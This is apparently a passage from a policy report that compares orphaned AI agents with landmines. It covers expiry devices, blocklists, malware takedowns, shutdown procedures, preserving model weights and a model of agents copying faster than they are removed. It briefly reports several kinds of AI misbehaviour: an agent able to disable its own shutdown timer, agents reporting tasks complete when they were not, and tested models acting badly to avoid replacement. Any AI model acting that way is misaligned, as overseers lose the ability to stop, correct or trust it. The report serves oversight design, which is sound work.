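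Where no host can do this, payment services and other intermediaries have to take part. The most instructive example is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's deposits so that outsiders cannot trace them. It is not an AI agent, but its creators had given up the power to change or stop its core code. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on a sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Within days companies had taken down its code, refused to relay its traffic and frozen some of the tokens it held. Its use fell sharply but never stopped, because the program kept running.

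The sanctions then failed in court. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could block only property, and that code nobody can control or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A law that blocks an agent as somebody's property may likewise fail when the agent has no owner. Lawyers drafting a power to block ownerless agents would need to avoid this problem, perhaps by placing the duty on the services that deal with the agent.

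### Who keeps the list

A developer can keep a list of its own unsupported products only while it is in business. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that is closing down to warn the authorities, but someone must then record the warning where banks, hosts and customers will look, and keep it there for years.

Neglected lists can themselves cause damage. ORDB, a volunteer blocklist of mail servers that spammers could exploit, closed in December 2006, but many mail systems kept consulting it. In March 2008 it began reporting every address as listed, and those systems rejected all incoming mail until their administrators stopped using the list. Publicly funded lists can also be at risk of losing support. In April 2025 the CVE programme, which assigns the standard reference numbers for software flaws, came within a day of losing its US government funding.

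The keeper also has to remove entries. A rival could report a working agent as abandoned, and an owner who returns from hospital needs a way to get their agent unblocked. Armies sometimes fake minefields to slow an enemy, and Amended Protocol II counts these "phoney" minefields as minefields. Whether the mines are real or not, a farmer loses the use of the land until someone establishes that it is safe.

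Hosts are probably the best source of entries for individual agents, since they can contact the customer and cut the agent's connections. But they are a poor choice to run the list, because each has an interest in keeping its paying customers off it. A public regulator would be a better choice, funded by a levy on hosts, with a deadline for answering appeals and a recheck date on each entry. Services that use the list also need a rule for what to do if the regulator closes and the entries stop being updated. Otherwise they will keep refusing agents that have since found new owners.

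## Devices built to expire

Signs, fences and blocklists stop working when nobody maintains them. A mine or an agent can instead have a built-in time limit, so that it stops unless somebody keeps it going. States first wrote this idea into mine law in 1907.

### The one-hour rule at sea

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the layer "ceases to control them" (U.S. Department of State text). It also forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

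The hour starts when whoever laid the mine loses control of it. If a crew guarded a drifting mine all day, the hour would begin only when they sailed away.

A mechanical switch can satisfy the rule for anchored mines. In one design, the pull of the cable holds the switch in the armed position, and a spring returns it to safe if the cable snaps. Article 3 allows anchored mines to stay live for longer while they are in place. States must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time" and, if they stop watching the mines, must warn ship owners as soon as military needs allow.

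States had several ways around these rules. Under Article 6, states without suitable mines had to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules also applied only if every state in the war had joined the convention. Bulgaria, which entered the First World War in 1915, signed it, but the Dutch government's treaty database records no Bulgarian ratification under *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*.

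No one seems to have counted how many drifting mines met the one-hour rule. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* reports little state practice to judge by since 1945, and the convention does not cover modern influence mines, which respond to a ship's magnetism or noise. Loose mines remain a danger. In March 2022 Turkish and Romanian navy divers dealt with mines drifting in the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for them.

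### Two time limits in one mine

On land, the United Nations' Amended Protocol II relies on two mechanisms. In self-destruction, a built-in device destroys the mine, normally by exploding it. In self-deactivation, a part the mine needs to work, such as its battery, runs out permanently. The protocol also defines self-neutralization, in which a device disables the mine but leaves it in one piece.

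Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-deactivation serves as the backup, and after 120 days no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work. For 10,000 mines, that means:

10,000 × 10% = up to 1,000 mines left after 30 days

10,000 × 0.1% = up to 10 mines still working after 120 days

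If the self-destruct device only just meets the standard, the battery must have died in at least 990 of the 1,000 remaining mines. A deminer who finds one of these mines cannot tell whether its battery is dead.

The limits cover anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and hand-laid ones outside fenced and guarded areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need expiry devices only "to the extent feasible". States could delay complying with the limits for up to nine years. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that China and Belarus did so. Those delays ended long ago.

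The 10 percent figure leaves out mines that never armed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, cites tests of the Gator, an American system that scatters mines from aircraft. In those tests, 99 percent of the mines survived landing, and 95 percent of the surviving anti-personnel mines armed. At those rates, about 495 of every 10,000 anti-personnel mines would land intact but unarmed, and somebody would still have to remove them.

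Another provision, Article 3(6), bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine has stopped. Such a device sets the mine off when somebody tampers with it. The agent Ash needed a similar rule because its background scripts could have kept running after it stopped.

### The Gulf War record

US forces used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators. No later use on that scale is recorded, so most knowledge of these mines in combat comes from that war.

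GAO quotes an Army manual on how the timer works. As the mine leaves its dispenser, it receives a physical arming signal, such as spin, and an electronic one, which also starts the self-destruct timer. Most systems can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After a delay for the aircraft or vehicle to get away, the mine tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and explodes at once. The others explode during the last fifth of their set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should run out within 120 days.

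The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 percent, which implies very few duds:

117,634 × 0.01% ≈ 12

Conventional Munitions Systems, a company that Kuwait paid to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable because the company had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired mine, while US forces said they had fired only 432. The objection is fair, but even without those 746, 1,231 duds remain, about a hundred times the 12 expected for the whole war. GAO answered that the department had offered no figures of its own, and that the department's project manager had visited the clearance and judged the company's records thorough. According to the Army's manual, 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That would mean between 2,400 and 5,900 duds, which fits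 the company's count far better than 12 does.

A 10 percent limit like the one states adopted in 1996 would have allowed about 11,800 mines to remain. The mines may have easily met that standard and still failed at least a hundred times as often as the Pentagon claimed.

The Kuwaiti count is much weaker evidence about the batteries, because a mine that failed to explode on time may already have had a dead battery when the deminers found it. In proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 American mines, none stayed live. However, former employees of the company told GAO that they had seen what they took to be Gator duds explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. They suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

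Timers also did not make up for missing records. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and advancing American units found themselves inside Gator minefields. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, though GAO thought the casualty records were too confused to rule them out.

### The case for and against timed mines

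Supporters argue that mines that destroy themselves within weeks protect troops without threatening farmers who return later. In 2020 the Department of Defense saw no need for separate rules on anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, because every mine in its operational stock had such safety features. Officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active past its set time at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020).

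Opponents answer that the victim still sets the mine off. Amnesty International USA calls self-destructing mines "equally indiscriminate" for that reason. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, likewise depends on what triggers the weapon and makes no exception for timers.

Self-destruction is also dangerous, since civilians near the mine don't know when it will explode. The timer saves deminers little work. Under the Army manual, troops must treat any mine they find after its set time as unexploded ordnance. Disposal teams wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50 percent safety margin, before approaching Gator duds, and then normally blow them up where they lie.

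Supporters of mines built to expire have the stronger argument about deaths long after a war, because ten working mines are far less dangerous than 10,000. Their argument is much weaker on clearance, because somebody must still search the whole area for a thousand mines, and in the Gulf War nobody had recorded where some of the mined areas were.

### US policy in 2026

Obama limited US use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Trump allowed mines with timers elsewhere, and Biden restored the Korean limit, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. Between 1991 and 2014, US forces used only a single anti-personnel mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Just Security.

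On 2 December 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden rules. The Department of War (2025), formerly the Defense Department, issued an interim policy that lets regional commanders use mines in major contingencies and other exceptional circumstances, with no geographic limit. The mines, whether scattered or laid by hand, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a self-deactivating backup. The department may also buy systems that soldiers can switch on and off remotely. A review was to recommend a replacement within 90 days, but no permanent policy appears to have followed. The interim policy applies until the secretary signs a new one.

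In March 2026 Iranian media showed mines near Shiraz that independent experts identified as anti-tank mines from the Gator system. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a visitor escorted by Iranian officials saw four of the mines in a village, where witnesses told him a 31-year-old father had died. The images showed no sign of anti-personnel mines. In April, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether US forces had used Gators and whether they had warned civilians. If the reports are right, this was the first major American use of anti-tank mines since 1991, according to *Understanding Landmines* by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group.

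The Army is also making timed mines easier to lay. Its truck-mounted Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 of them over about 32 acres, and in May 2026 a driverless version laid two minefields without human help (Sampson 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*).

### Four ways to make an agent expire

Most of what an agent depends on now keeps running by default, unlike a timed mine. A server subscription renews until somebody cancels it, and a card on file can be charged until it expires. Making an agent expire means reversing that default, so that the agent stops unless somebody acts to keep it running.

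Computer scientists have built expiry into systems since at least 1989, when Cary Gray and David Cheriton described "leases" for machines that share files. If a machine crashed while it held a claim on a file, the claim expired after a short time, and the other machines could carry on. The four devices below apply the same principle to an agent.

| Device | Who keeps the time | What stops | What may go on |
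|---|---|---|---|
| Credential that lapses | The service that issued it | The agent's use of that service | Everything else, including spending |
| Lease on computing | The host | The program, its timers and its scripts | Copies on other hosts |
| Check-in that needs an answer | The agent's own program or an outside service | Whatever the designer connected to it | Scripts the designer forgot |
| Spending cap | The model company, bank or wallet | Work that costs money | Work that is free or already paid for |

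A spending cap is the closest equivalent to a mine's battery, but only if it covers the agent's whole life. The agent in the earlier example costs $1.20 a day until an endless exchange with another agent raises that to $29.04. A cap of $2 a day would not affect the normal agent and would halt the runaway one in under two hours, but the cap would reset at midnight and the exchange could start again. A lifetime cap would end the exchange unless somebody topped up the account. The standard budget tools of the big cloud companies are weaker than either cap, because by default they let the spending continue and only send a warning email, which nobody reads if the owner has gone.

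GitHub, a site where programmers store code and run automatic jobs, switches off a public project's scheduled jobs if nothing in the project changes for 60 days. Some programmers found this a nuisance and published small tools that make a trivial change every few weeks, so the project looks active even when nobody has touched it.

### One renewal cycle

The invoice agent described earlier has a mailbox token that renews itself and a bank credential valid until 2028, so neither would stop it soon after the bookkeeper left. Suppose instead that the bank's credentials expire after 30 days unless a person renews them. All the details are invented.

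1. On day 0 the bookkeeper sets up the agent. The bank records her as the person responsible and the finance manager as her deputy.
2. On day 23 the bank asks her to renew. She logs in with her phone, looks through the payments the agent has made and confirms. The new credential lasts until day 53.
3. On day 40 she leaves the firm. Nobody tells the bank, and the agent goes on paying invoices.
4. On day 46 the bank sends its next request to her closed account. Three days later it writes to the finance manager, who takes the message for spam.
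5. On day 53 the credential lapses.
6. On day 54 the timer starts the program at 7 a.m. as usual. The model picks out an invoice and the program sends the payment, which the bank refuses. The program logs the error and tries again the next morning.
7. On day 75 a supplier phones about an unpaid bill. The finance manager finds the agent, and either takes it over and renews the credential or shuts it down.

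The agent could spend the firm's money for 13 days after its owner left. That period would have been 30 days, the most this arrangement allows, if she had left just after renewing, and seven if she had left just before the next request.

The missed renewal stopped only the payments. The mailbox token still renewed itself, so the agent went on reading the firm's post and running up small charges for the model. A lease on the server would have stopped both. But the failed payments were useful, because they led the firm to an agent it had forgotten.

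### Choosing how long a lease lasts

In this example, the missed renewal led to a late bill for the firm. If the agent had been booking appointments at a clinic, patients might have missed treatment. Owners who are still around also miss renewals. In December 2018, a security certificate in Ericsson's network software expired, and about 32 million customers of the British phone company O2 lost mobile data for most of a day.

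Shorter leases catch orphans sooner and stop more agents by mistake. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents and its staff overlook 2 percent of renewal requests:

Monthly leases: 200 × 12 × 2% = 48 agents stopped by mistake each year

Yearly leases: 200 × 1 × 2% = 4 agents stopped by mistake each year

With monthly leases an orphaned agent would keep running for about two weeks on average, and with yearly leases for about six months. It makes sense to give an agent that can move money a short lease and one that only reads a public web page a long one. Staff who get too many renewal requests will start approving them without looking.

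A lapse should therefore be easy to reverse at first. It should neutralize the agent, in the protocol's terms, and leave its files intact so that a returning owner can log in and carry on. Deletion can follow a few months later.

The timer is simple to build, since it is little more than a date in a database. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issues free security certificates, valid for 90 days or less, to hundreds of millions of websites. Software renews nearly all of them, so a renewal shows only that the website's machine is still running. An orphaned agent may still be running too, so a person has to renew its timer.

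### Inside the agent or at the service

A developer can put the timer in the agent's own program. Every installation then includes it, even those the developer doesn't know about, and it works without cooperation from hosts or banks. Spore.fun's agents worked this way and had to raise money within a fixed period or shut themselves down.

Anyone who alters a copy of an agent can remove its built-in shutdown timer, and an agent with full command-line access to its machine may be able to change the timer too. The timer can also fail, as scheduled jobs often did in *Agents of Chaos*. If one of those failed jobs had been responsible for shutting the agent down, the agent would have kept running.

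The sea mine with the spring-loaded switch avoids that problem because the cable has to keep pulling for the mine to stay armed. An agent's program could likewise need new permission from an outside service each day before it starts. If the service failed or nobody answered, the agent would stay off. The drawback is that an outage at the service would stop every agent that relied on it.

A timer at the bank or the host is harder to defeat than one in the agent's code, which can be removed. The bank refuses an expired credential no matter which program presents it, but an agent using its owner's ordinary password would still get around the limit.

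Wrong settings are a danger with both mines and agents. The bookkeeper could enter 3,000 days instead of 30, or tick a box for automatic renewal to save herself trouble. A second limit, such as a lifetime spending cap, catches some of these mistakes, much as the battery backs up a mine's self-destruct device. If the timer fails in one agent in ten and the cap fails in one in a hundred, both fail in one in a thousand, provided the failures are unrelated. But the failures may be related. GAO warned that a fault in one type of mine could affect the others, because the Pentagon has used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design in all its mines since 1970. An agent's timer and cap may both be wrong because one hurried employee filled them in on the same page.

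The host is the best place for a lease because it can stop the whole agent at once. Hosts have little reason to cut off paying customers, so a law could require them to renew a machine only if a person has logged in within the past year. That would not reach an agent that runs on its owner's computer with a downloaded open-weights model, because there is no outside host to end its lease.

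## Disabling what has been found

An agent with a lease can stop when nobody renews the lease, even if nobody has noticed the agent. Most agents have no lease, just as most mines have no timer, so somebody has to disable each one after finding it.

### Clearing a minefield

Deminers searching by hand work along lanes about a metre wide. They check for tripwires, cut back the plants and sweep a metal detector over the bare soil. When it sounds, they dig towards the spot from the side or probe at a shallow angle, so that no tool presses on the top of a mine. Most signals come from nails, cartridge cases and bits of wire, but deminers have to treat each one as a mine until they can see what it is.

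Deminers usually destroy a mine where it lies. A specialist places a small explosive charge beside it, everyone withdraws, and the charge sets off the mine. Lifting the mine out would disturb an old fuze, and some mines have anti-handling devices.

Dogs smell the explosive, so scrap metal doesn't mislead them. A handler sends the dog across a marked box of ground, and it sits down when it detects something. A second dog then searches the same box in case the first missed a mine. In Cambodia and Angola, teams also use giant pouched rats, which are too light to set off most mines. A person still has to dig up whatever the animals find.

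Machines beat the ground with spinning chains or churn it with a toothed drum. They detonate or smash most mines but leave some intact, so deminers or dogs usually check the ground afterwards. Steep slopes, marshes and thick woods keep machines out.

### Output, cost and casualties

Deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres in 2025, 81 percent of it in Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, according to MAG. They destroyed 115,453 mines, 12 percent fewer than the 131,190 that MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025) gives for 2024. Cambodia cleared the most land that year, but Zimbabwe destroyed the most mines, 31,672, because the Rhodesian army had packed them densely along the border.

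A deminer working by hand typically clears a few dozen square metres a day, and less where the soil is full of scrap. At 30 square metres a day for 200 days a year, the 2025 total would take:

162,880,000 ÷ (30 × 200) ≈ 27,000 deminers working for a year

Dogs and machines cover ground many times faster than manual deminers, so programmes use them wherever the land allows. Clearance costs vary widely. At an illustrative $1 per square metre, with one mine for every 1,400 square metres cleared, each mine costs $1,400 to remove, though many cost only a few dollars to make.

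An often repeated estimate from the 1990s is that one deminer dies and two are injured for every 5,000 mines removed. At that rate, 23 deminers would have died and 46 would have been injured in 2025. The real toll is probably lower because teams now have better protective equipment and procedures, but in January 2025 an old anti-tank mine killed two Cambodian deminers who were trying to remove it from a rice field.

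### PlugX, a program without an operator

Nobody appears to have shut down orphaned AI agents on a large scale across many owners' computers. The closest precedent is the removal of malware that its operators had lost control of.

PlugX lets hackers control other people's Windows computers remotely. Mustang Panda, a group the FBI believes the Chinese government pays, used a version that also spreads through USB drives. Someone who opens an infected drive sees a shortcut. Clicking it opens their files, which PlugX has moved to a hidden folder, and also copies PlugX to the computer. The computer then infects other drives plugged into it.

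Each computer infected with the PlugX malware contacted a fixed internet address for commands. By September 2023 no server was responding there, but the computers kept trying to connect. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, describe what they did next at Sekoia, a French security company.

1. They took over the address for $7.
2. They set up a simple server there that recorded the calls and sent no orders, an arrangement known as a sinkhole. It received about 1,000 requests a second.
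3. They counted the callers. Over six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.
4. They worked out how to give PlugX orders. Its messages used an encryption key in two parts, one stored in the program and the other supplied by the server, so whoever held the address could supply the missing part. One of the orders PlugX accepted was to delete itself.
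5. They offered national authorities a way to send that order to computers in their own countries.

The daily count is a better guide to the number of infected computers than the six-month total, because many home connections change IP address, so one computer can be counted several times. Neither count is exact, since a whole office may share one address.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes how the deletion worked. PlugX deleted the files it had created and the settings that started it with Windows. It then wrote a short script and stopped running. The script removed the program, its folder and finally itself. The FBI tested the deletion command beforehand and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate files or functions.

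heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reports that French authorities cleaned several thousand computers in the summer of 2024. The FBI obtained its first warrant on 28 August and needed nine in all because each lasted only 14 days. The Justice Department says the American operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks. It may have missed many more, since over 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, although addresses and machines don't match one to one. The command could reach a computer only while the computer was on and contacting the server.

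Thirty-four countries asked for data on networks infected with PlugX, and ten went on to remove the malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or about eleven each. Some addresses may have received repeated messages because several computers shared them, or because infected USB drives brought PlugX back after its removal.

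The self-delete command leaves the USB drives infected. Aimé and Meslay also devised a way to clean the drives, but it worked only on those plugged in at the time, and it rearranged the owner's files. The authorities mostly used the simpler command, much as clearance teams in Kosovo once removed only what was visible on the surface.

PlugX was easy to remove because its makers had built in a delete command and protected it badly. A well-secured agent would reject a delete command from an unauthorized sender, so this method would work best on poorly secured agents.

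### Emotet, a network taken from its operators

Emotet's operators used infected email attachments to get into computers, then sold the access to other criminals. They were still active in January 2021, when police from several countries gained control of the network from the inside, as Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes.

Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers roughly every fifteen minutes and downloaded updates from them. The police replaced the update on one server with their own file. It changed the encryption keys and replaced the list of criminal servers with a list of police servers, so the criminals could no longer control a computer that installed it. The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) estimates that Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers worldwide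 since April 2020. More than 45,000 American computers were still infected, and about 2,000 had received the police file by 19 February.

The German federal police then had Emotet uninstall itself at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. They had left it in place for three months, cut off from its operators, to collect evidence and identify victims. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the uninstaller removed the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the program file. An inactive file could therefore remain on the computer, like a neutralized mine left in the ground.

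The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that the police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, such as programs that steal bank passwords. The agent Ash poses the same problem, because its background scripts could keep running after it is shut down. Emotet returned in November 2021, when another criminal network began installing it on computers.

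### Acting on other people's computers

In both operations, the authorities changed software on private computers without first asking the owners, who mostly did not know their machines were infected.

In the United States, the FBI relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016 the rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of computers across the country if they are in five or more judicial districts and somebody has damaged them "without authorization". The FBI argued that infecting a computer counts as damaging it. In the Emotet case, foreign police had replaced the file on a server abroad, but the FBI still sought a warrant in case a court treated the operation as a joint one.

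The American warrant in the PlugX operation did not cover computers in other countries, so the server requested each machine's address and the FBI had the delete command sent only to those in the United States. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the work in the ten participating countries, each of which acted under its own law. Mine clearance also depends on the consent of the state that controls the land, even if a foreign charity does the work.

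A stricter approach would also require the consent of each computer's owner. *An Introduction to Cyber Peacekeeping* (2017) models "malware action" on mine action, with seven phases from an invitation through inspection and removal to monitoring and recovery. Peacekeepers would act only if the network's owner invited them. This would suit a ministry or a hospital after a war, but it would have reached few of the home computers infected with PlugX, whose owners had no reason to ask for help.

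Critics accept that these operations improve security but worry about the government's power to carry them out. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, calls two takedowns a success for cybersecurity but the government's legal theory "frightening". The FBI in effect replies that a judge approves each operation and the warrant limits what agents may do. The PlugX warrant, for example, did not allow them to read or copy the owners' documents. But the owners have no lawyer at the hearing, so the judge hears only the government's account of what is safe and necessary.

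Notifying owners is a weaker point. For PlugX, the FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, because early publicity would have let the hackers alter the program. It then relied on a public announcement and on internet providers to tell their customers, which is reasonable if the providers pass the message on. In the 2023 operation against Qakbot, another network of infected computers, an unnamed FBI source said that victims would not be told, according to Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023). An owner who never hears of the infection cannot check for stolen passwords or complain about damage.

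iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that in April 2026 the FBI changed settings on thousands of home and small-office routers, without the owners' prior knowledge, to shut out Russian military intelligence. In an earlier router operation, the Justice Department made changes that owners could undo with a factory reset. Reversible changes are easier to justify because a mistake does the owner less harm.

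Private rescuers have a weaker claim to intervene. *AntibIoTic* (2017) proposed a program that would break into poorly secured devices to keep criminals out. It acknowledges that this is illegal in several countries and that criminals could hijack the rescuers' network. Aimé and Meslay could technically have deleted PlugX themselves, but they left the decision to national authorities. Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise favours leaving such operations to police, with standard criteria for consent between states so that states need not negotiate each case separately.

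None of this gives police clear authority over an ordinary orphaned agent. Rule 41 covers computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, but the analyst who set up the complaint-copying agent had permission to do so. The warrant theory would apply only if the agent, or somebody who had hijacked it, began breaking into other computers. Otherwise, authority has to come from the company that owns the account, from the host's contract with its customer, or from a new law. Such a law should require notice to the owner and a waiting period, and should let the host cut the agent's network connections in the meantime.

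### Shutting down one agent

Companies that run many agents have some guidance on retiring them. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends a register of agents, a named owner for each, an emergency stop and an automated procedure for planned retirement. It warns that without these a company's agents become "a graveyard of undocumented services with forgotten owners". The advice assumes the company prepared in advance, but someone who finds an abandoned agent may have to work out most of this from scratch.

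Suppose an administrator finds the analyst's agent described at the start of this report, which copies customer complaints from a mailbox into a sales database every night. The details in the following steps are invented.

1. **Look for dependants.** The administrator checks which people and programs read the complaints in the database, and finds that the sales team uses them for a report every Monday. The team needs another source before the agent stops.
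2. **Stop the triggers.** The administrator turns off the nightly timer and any incoming messages that can start the agent. Doing this between runs avoids leaving half a night's complaints in the database. The administrator also looks for timers and scripts that the agent created.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** The administrator disables the agent's accounts so that it cannot log in again, cancels its current sessions, and withdraws its keys to the database and the model.
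4. **Remove the identity everywhere.** The agent has an entry in the company directory, a separate user account in the database and an access grant that the analyst approved for the mailbox. Each needs deleting, along with the agent's entry in any register that tells other programs they can use it.
5. **Stop the host.** The administrator copies the disk and shuts down the server. Many cloud systems start a replacement when a server fails, so that setting has to go first.
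6. **Archive the records.** The logs, instructions and a list of the changes go into storage that other programs cannot reach. The archive should leave out the credentials.
7. **Watch for a return.** For the next month, the administrator checks for attempts to log in with the old credentials. An attempt would mean that a copy of the agent, or somebody with its keys, is still active.

If the agent is already sending money to a fraudster, the administrator would cut the server's network connections and revoke the bank credential at once, and look for dependants only afterwards.

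The administrator shouldn't rely on the agent to shut itself down. PlugX ran a fixed routine when it received the delete command, but a model may misunderstand an instruction or report success too early. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported tasks as complete when the state of their systems showed otherwise. The administrator has to check the timers, accounts and server directly.

### Sessions and identities

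Revoking an agent's session logs it out, while removing its identity prevents it from logging back in. The difference is easy to miss because either step can stop the agent for a while.

When the agent logs in to the mailbox, it starts a session and receives a token that proves it has logged in. The token expires, often after about an hour. The agent's identity is the account it logs in with, including the account's permissions and its password, key or certificate. If the administrator cancels only the token, the agent can use its key to get another within seconds, so an alert may be marked as resolved while the agent is still working.

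Deleting an agent's account may not end its access immediately, because some services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking the directory to see whether the account still exists. If an agent obtains a one-hour token at 9:50 and the administrator deletes its account at 10:00, the token may keep working until 10:50, long enough for the agent to copy a mailbox. Where a service cannot cancel a token early, the administrator has to block the agent at that service or stop its host.

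An agent may also have an identity in each service it uses. Removing it from the company directory does not remove it from a database that keeps its own list of users, and closing the analyst's account may not cancel a key that the analyst created for the agent.

If several programs share a key, cancelling it would break them all, so the administrator first has to issue new keys to the programs that should continue. Nobody can cancel the key that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, so outsiders can only stop the agent's host or persuade services to refuse payments from the wallet.

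### The harm of switching off

Civilians lose nothing when deminers destroy a mine after a war, but an abandoned agent may still be useful to people who have never heard of its owner. For example, the dentists' booking agent keeps filling appointments after the start-up that built it has closed, and patients may have no other way to book at night.

The administrator can look for dependants by reading access logs, but a program that uses the agent's output once a year may not appear in the past month's records. Stopping the agent temporarily reveals some of the dependants that the logs miss. System administrators call this a scream test, because they wait to see who complains. Software companies schedule short outages before they withdraw a feature, so that customers whose programs still need it find out while the company can turn it back on. Neither method suits an agent that monitors a patient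 or a power supply, because somebody could be hurt before anyone complains. Such an agent needs a replacement before anyone stops it.

Dependence can also be emotional. Soulmate, an AI companion app, closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks, in *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), studied the reactions of 58 users. Some grieved as they might for a person, others took the closure much more lightly, and some tried to recreate their companion in another app. The study shows that the loss can be serious, but it can't show how often because the participants were a small group of volunteers.

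Users can feel a loss when an AI companion changes, even if it keeps running. In February 2023 the company behind the app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users complained that their companions had become cold or turned into strangers. Moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. For these users, replacing an agent's model could be almost as upsetting as turning the agent off.

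Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, ran out of money in December 2024. The robots relied on the company's servers, and parents had to explain to their children why Moxie would stop talking. Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server at home. This kept some of the robots working, but families now have to maintain a system that its maker no longer supports, and some will neglect it.

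The users of these services knew the company was closing or changing the product, but the host of an orphaned agent may have to tell users itself. It should therefore notify the agent's regular users as well as its owner, and give the users time to save their conversations or find an alternative. Character.AI's users may not have to do either because a buyer has come forward.

The harm that a shutdown would do to users is a reason to shut an agent down slowly, but a poor reason to leave it running without an owner. A companion app with nobody in charge may handle a suicidal user badly, and nobody will correct it. If people need the agent, somebody should take responsibility for running it. If nobody will, its users need notice and help before it closes.

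### What to keep

The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to destroy their mines, but Article 3 lets them keep some for training and for developing ways to detect, clear or destroy mines. They may keep only the "minimum number absolutely necessary". The treaty gives no figure, though many of the negotiators had in mind hundreds or thousands, not tens of thousands. Landmine Monitor reports that Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000, and that Angola disposed of its last 511 in 2024. Finland has since left the treaty. Article 7(1)(d) requires members to report the types and quantities they keep and the institutions that hold them.

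Some AI companies also keep what they retire. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that the models have interests that matter. It also pointed to tests in which Claude models facing replacement sometimes behaved badly to avoid it.

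Storing a model's weights is a small obstacle. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. But Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. If an AI company went bankrupt, its weights would be property to sell, or to abandon if nobody wanted them.

Preserving a model's weights does not preserve the agents built on it. The deployer or host usually holds an agent's instructions, memory and logs, which can contain other people's private messages. An archived agent should keep none of its working credentials, so that a person who opens the archive cannot simply restart it. An agent archived this way is more like an inert classroom mine than the live mines that Article 3 covers.

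Article 3's limit would suit orphaned agents well. An investigator could keep a full copy of an agent that had caused serious harm, and a court could order a copy kept for a lawsuit. A register would list each copy's holder, purpose and deletion date. There would be no need to keep a full copy of most orphaned agents. The company could keep the logs of the analyst's agent for a year, in case a customer asks where a complaint went, and then delete them.

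## Copying, updating and takeover

Destroying a mine lowers the number of mines for good unless somebody lays another, but deleting an agent may not lower the number of agents for long, because a person, a backup system or the agent itself can make a new copy in minutes.

### When copying outpaces removal

A simple model of population growth shows how copying and removal compete:

N(next) = N(1 + g − c)

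N is the number of orphaned agents at the start of a month. The copying rate, g, is the number of agents that copying adds during the month as a share of N, and the removal rate, c, is the share of N that companies, hosts and police shut down. The number of agents falls only if c is larger than g. Where nobody is laying mines, the equivalent of g is zero, so steady clearance always reduces the number of mines.

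Suppose 1,000 orphaned copies of one agent are running, and hosts remove 15 percent of the copies each month. All the numbers are invented. If copying adds 5 percent a month, removal wins:

N(next) = N(1 + 0.05 − 0.15) = 0.90N

After 12 months: 1,000 × 0.90¹² ≈ 282 copies

If copying adds 20 percent a month, removal loses:

N(next) = N(1 + 0.20 − 0.15) = 1.05N

After 12 months: 1,000 × 1.05¹² ≈ 1,796 copies

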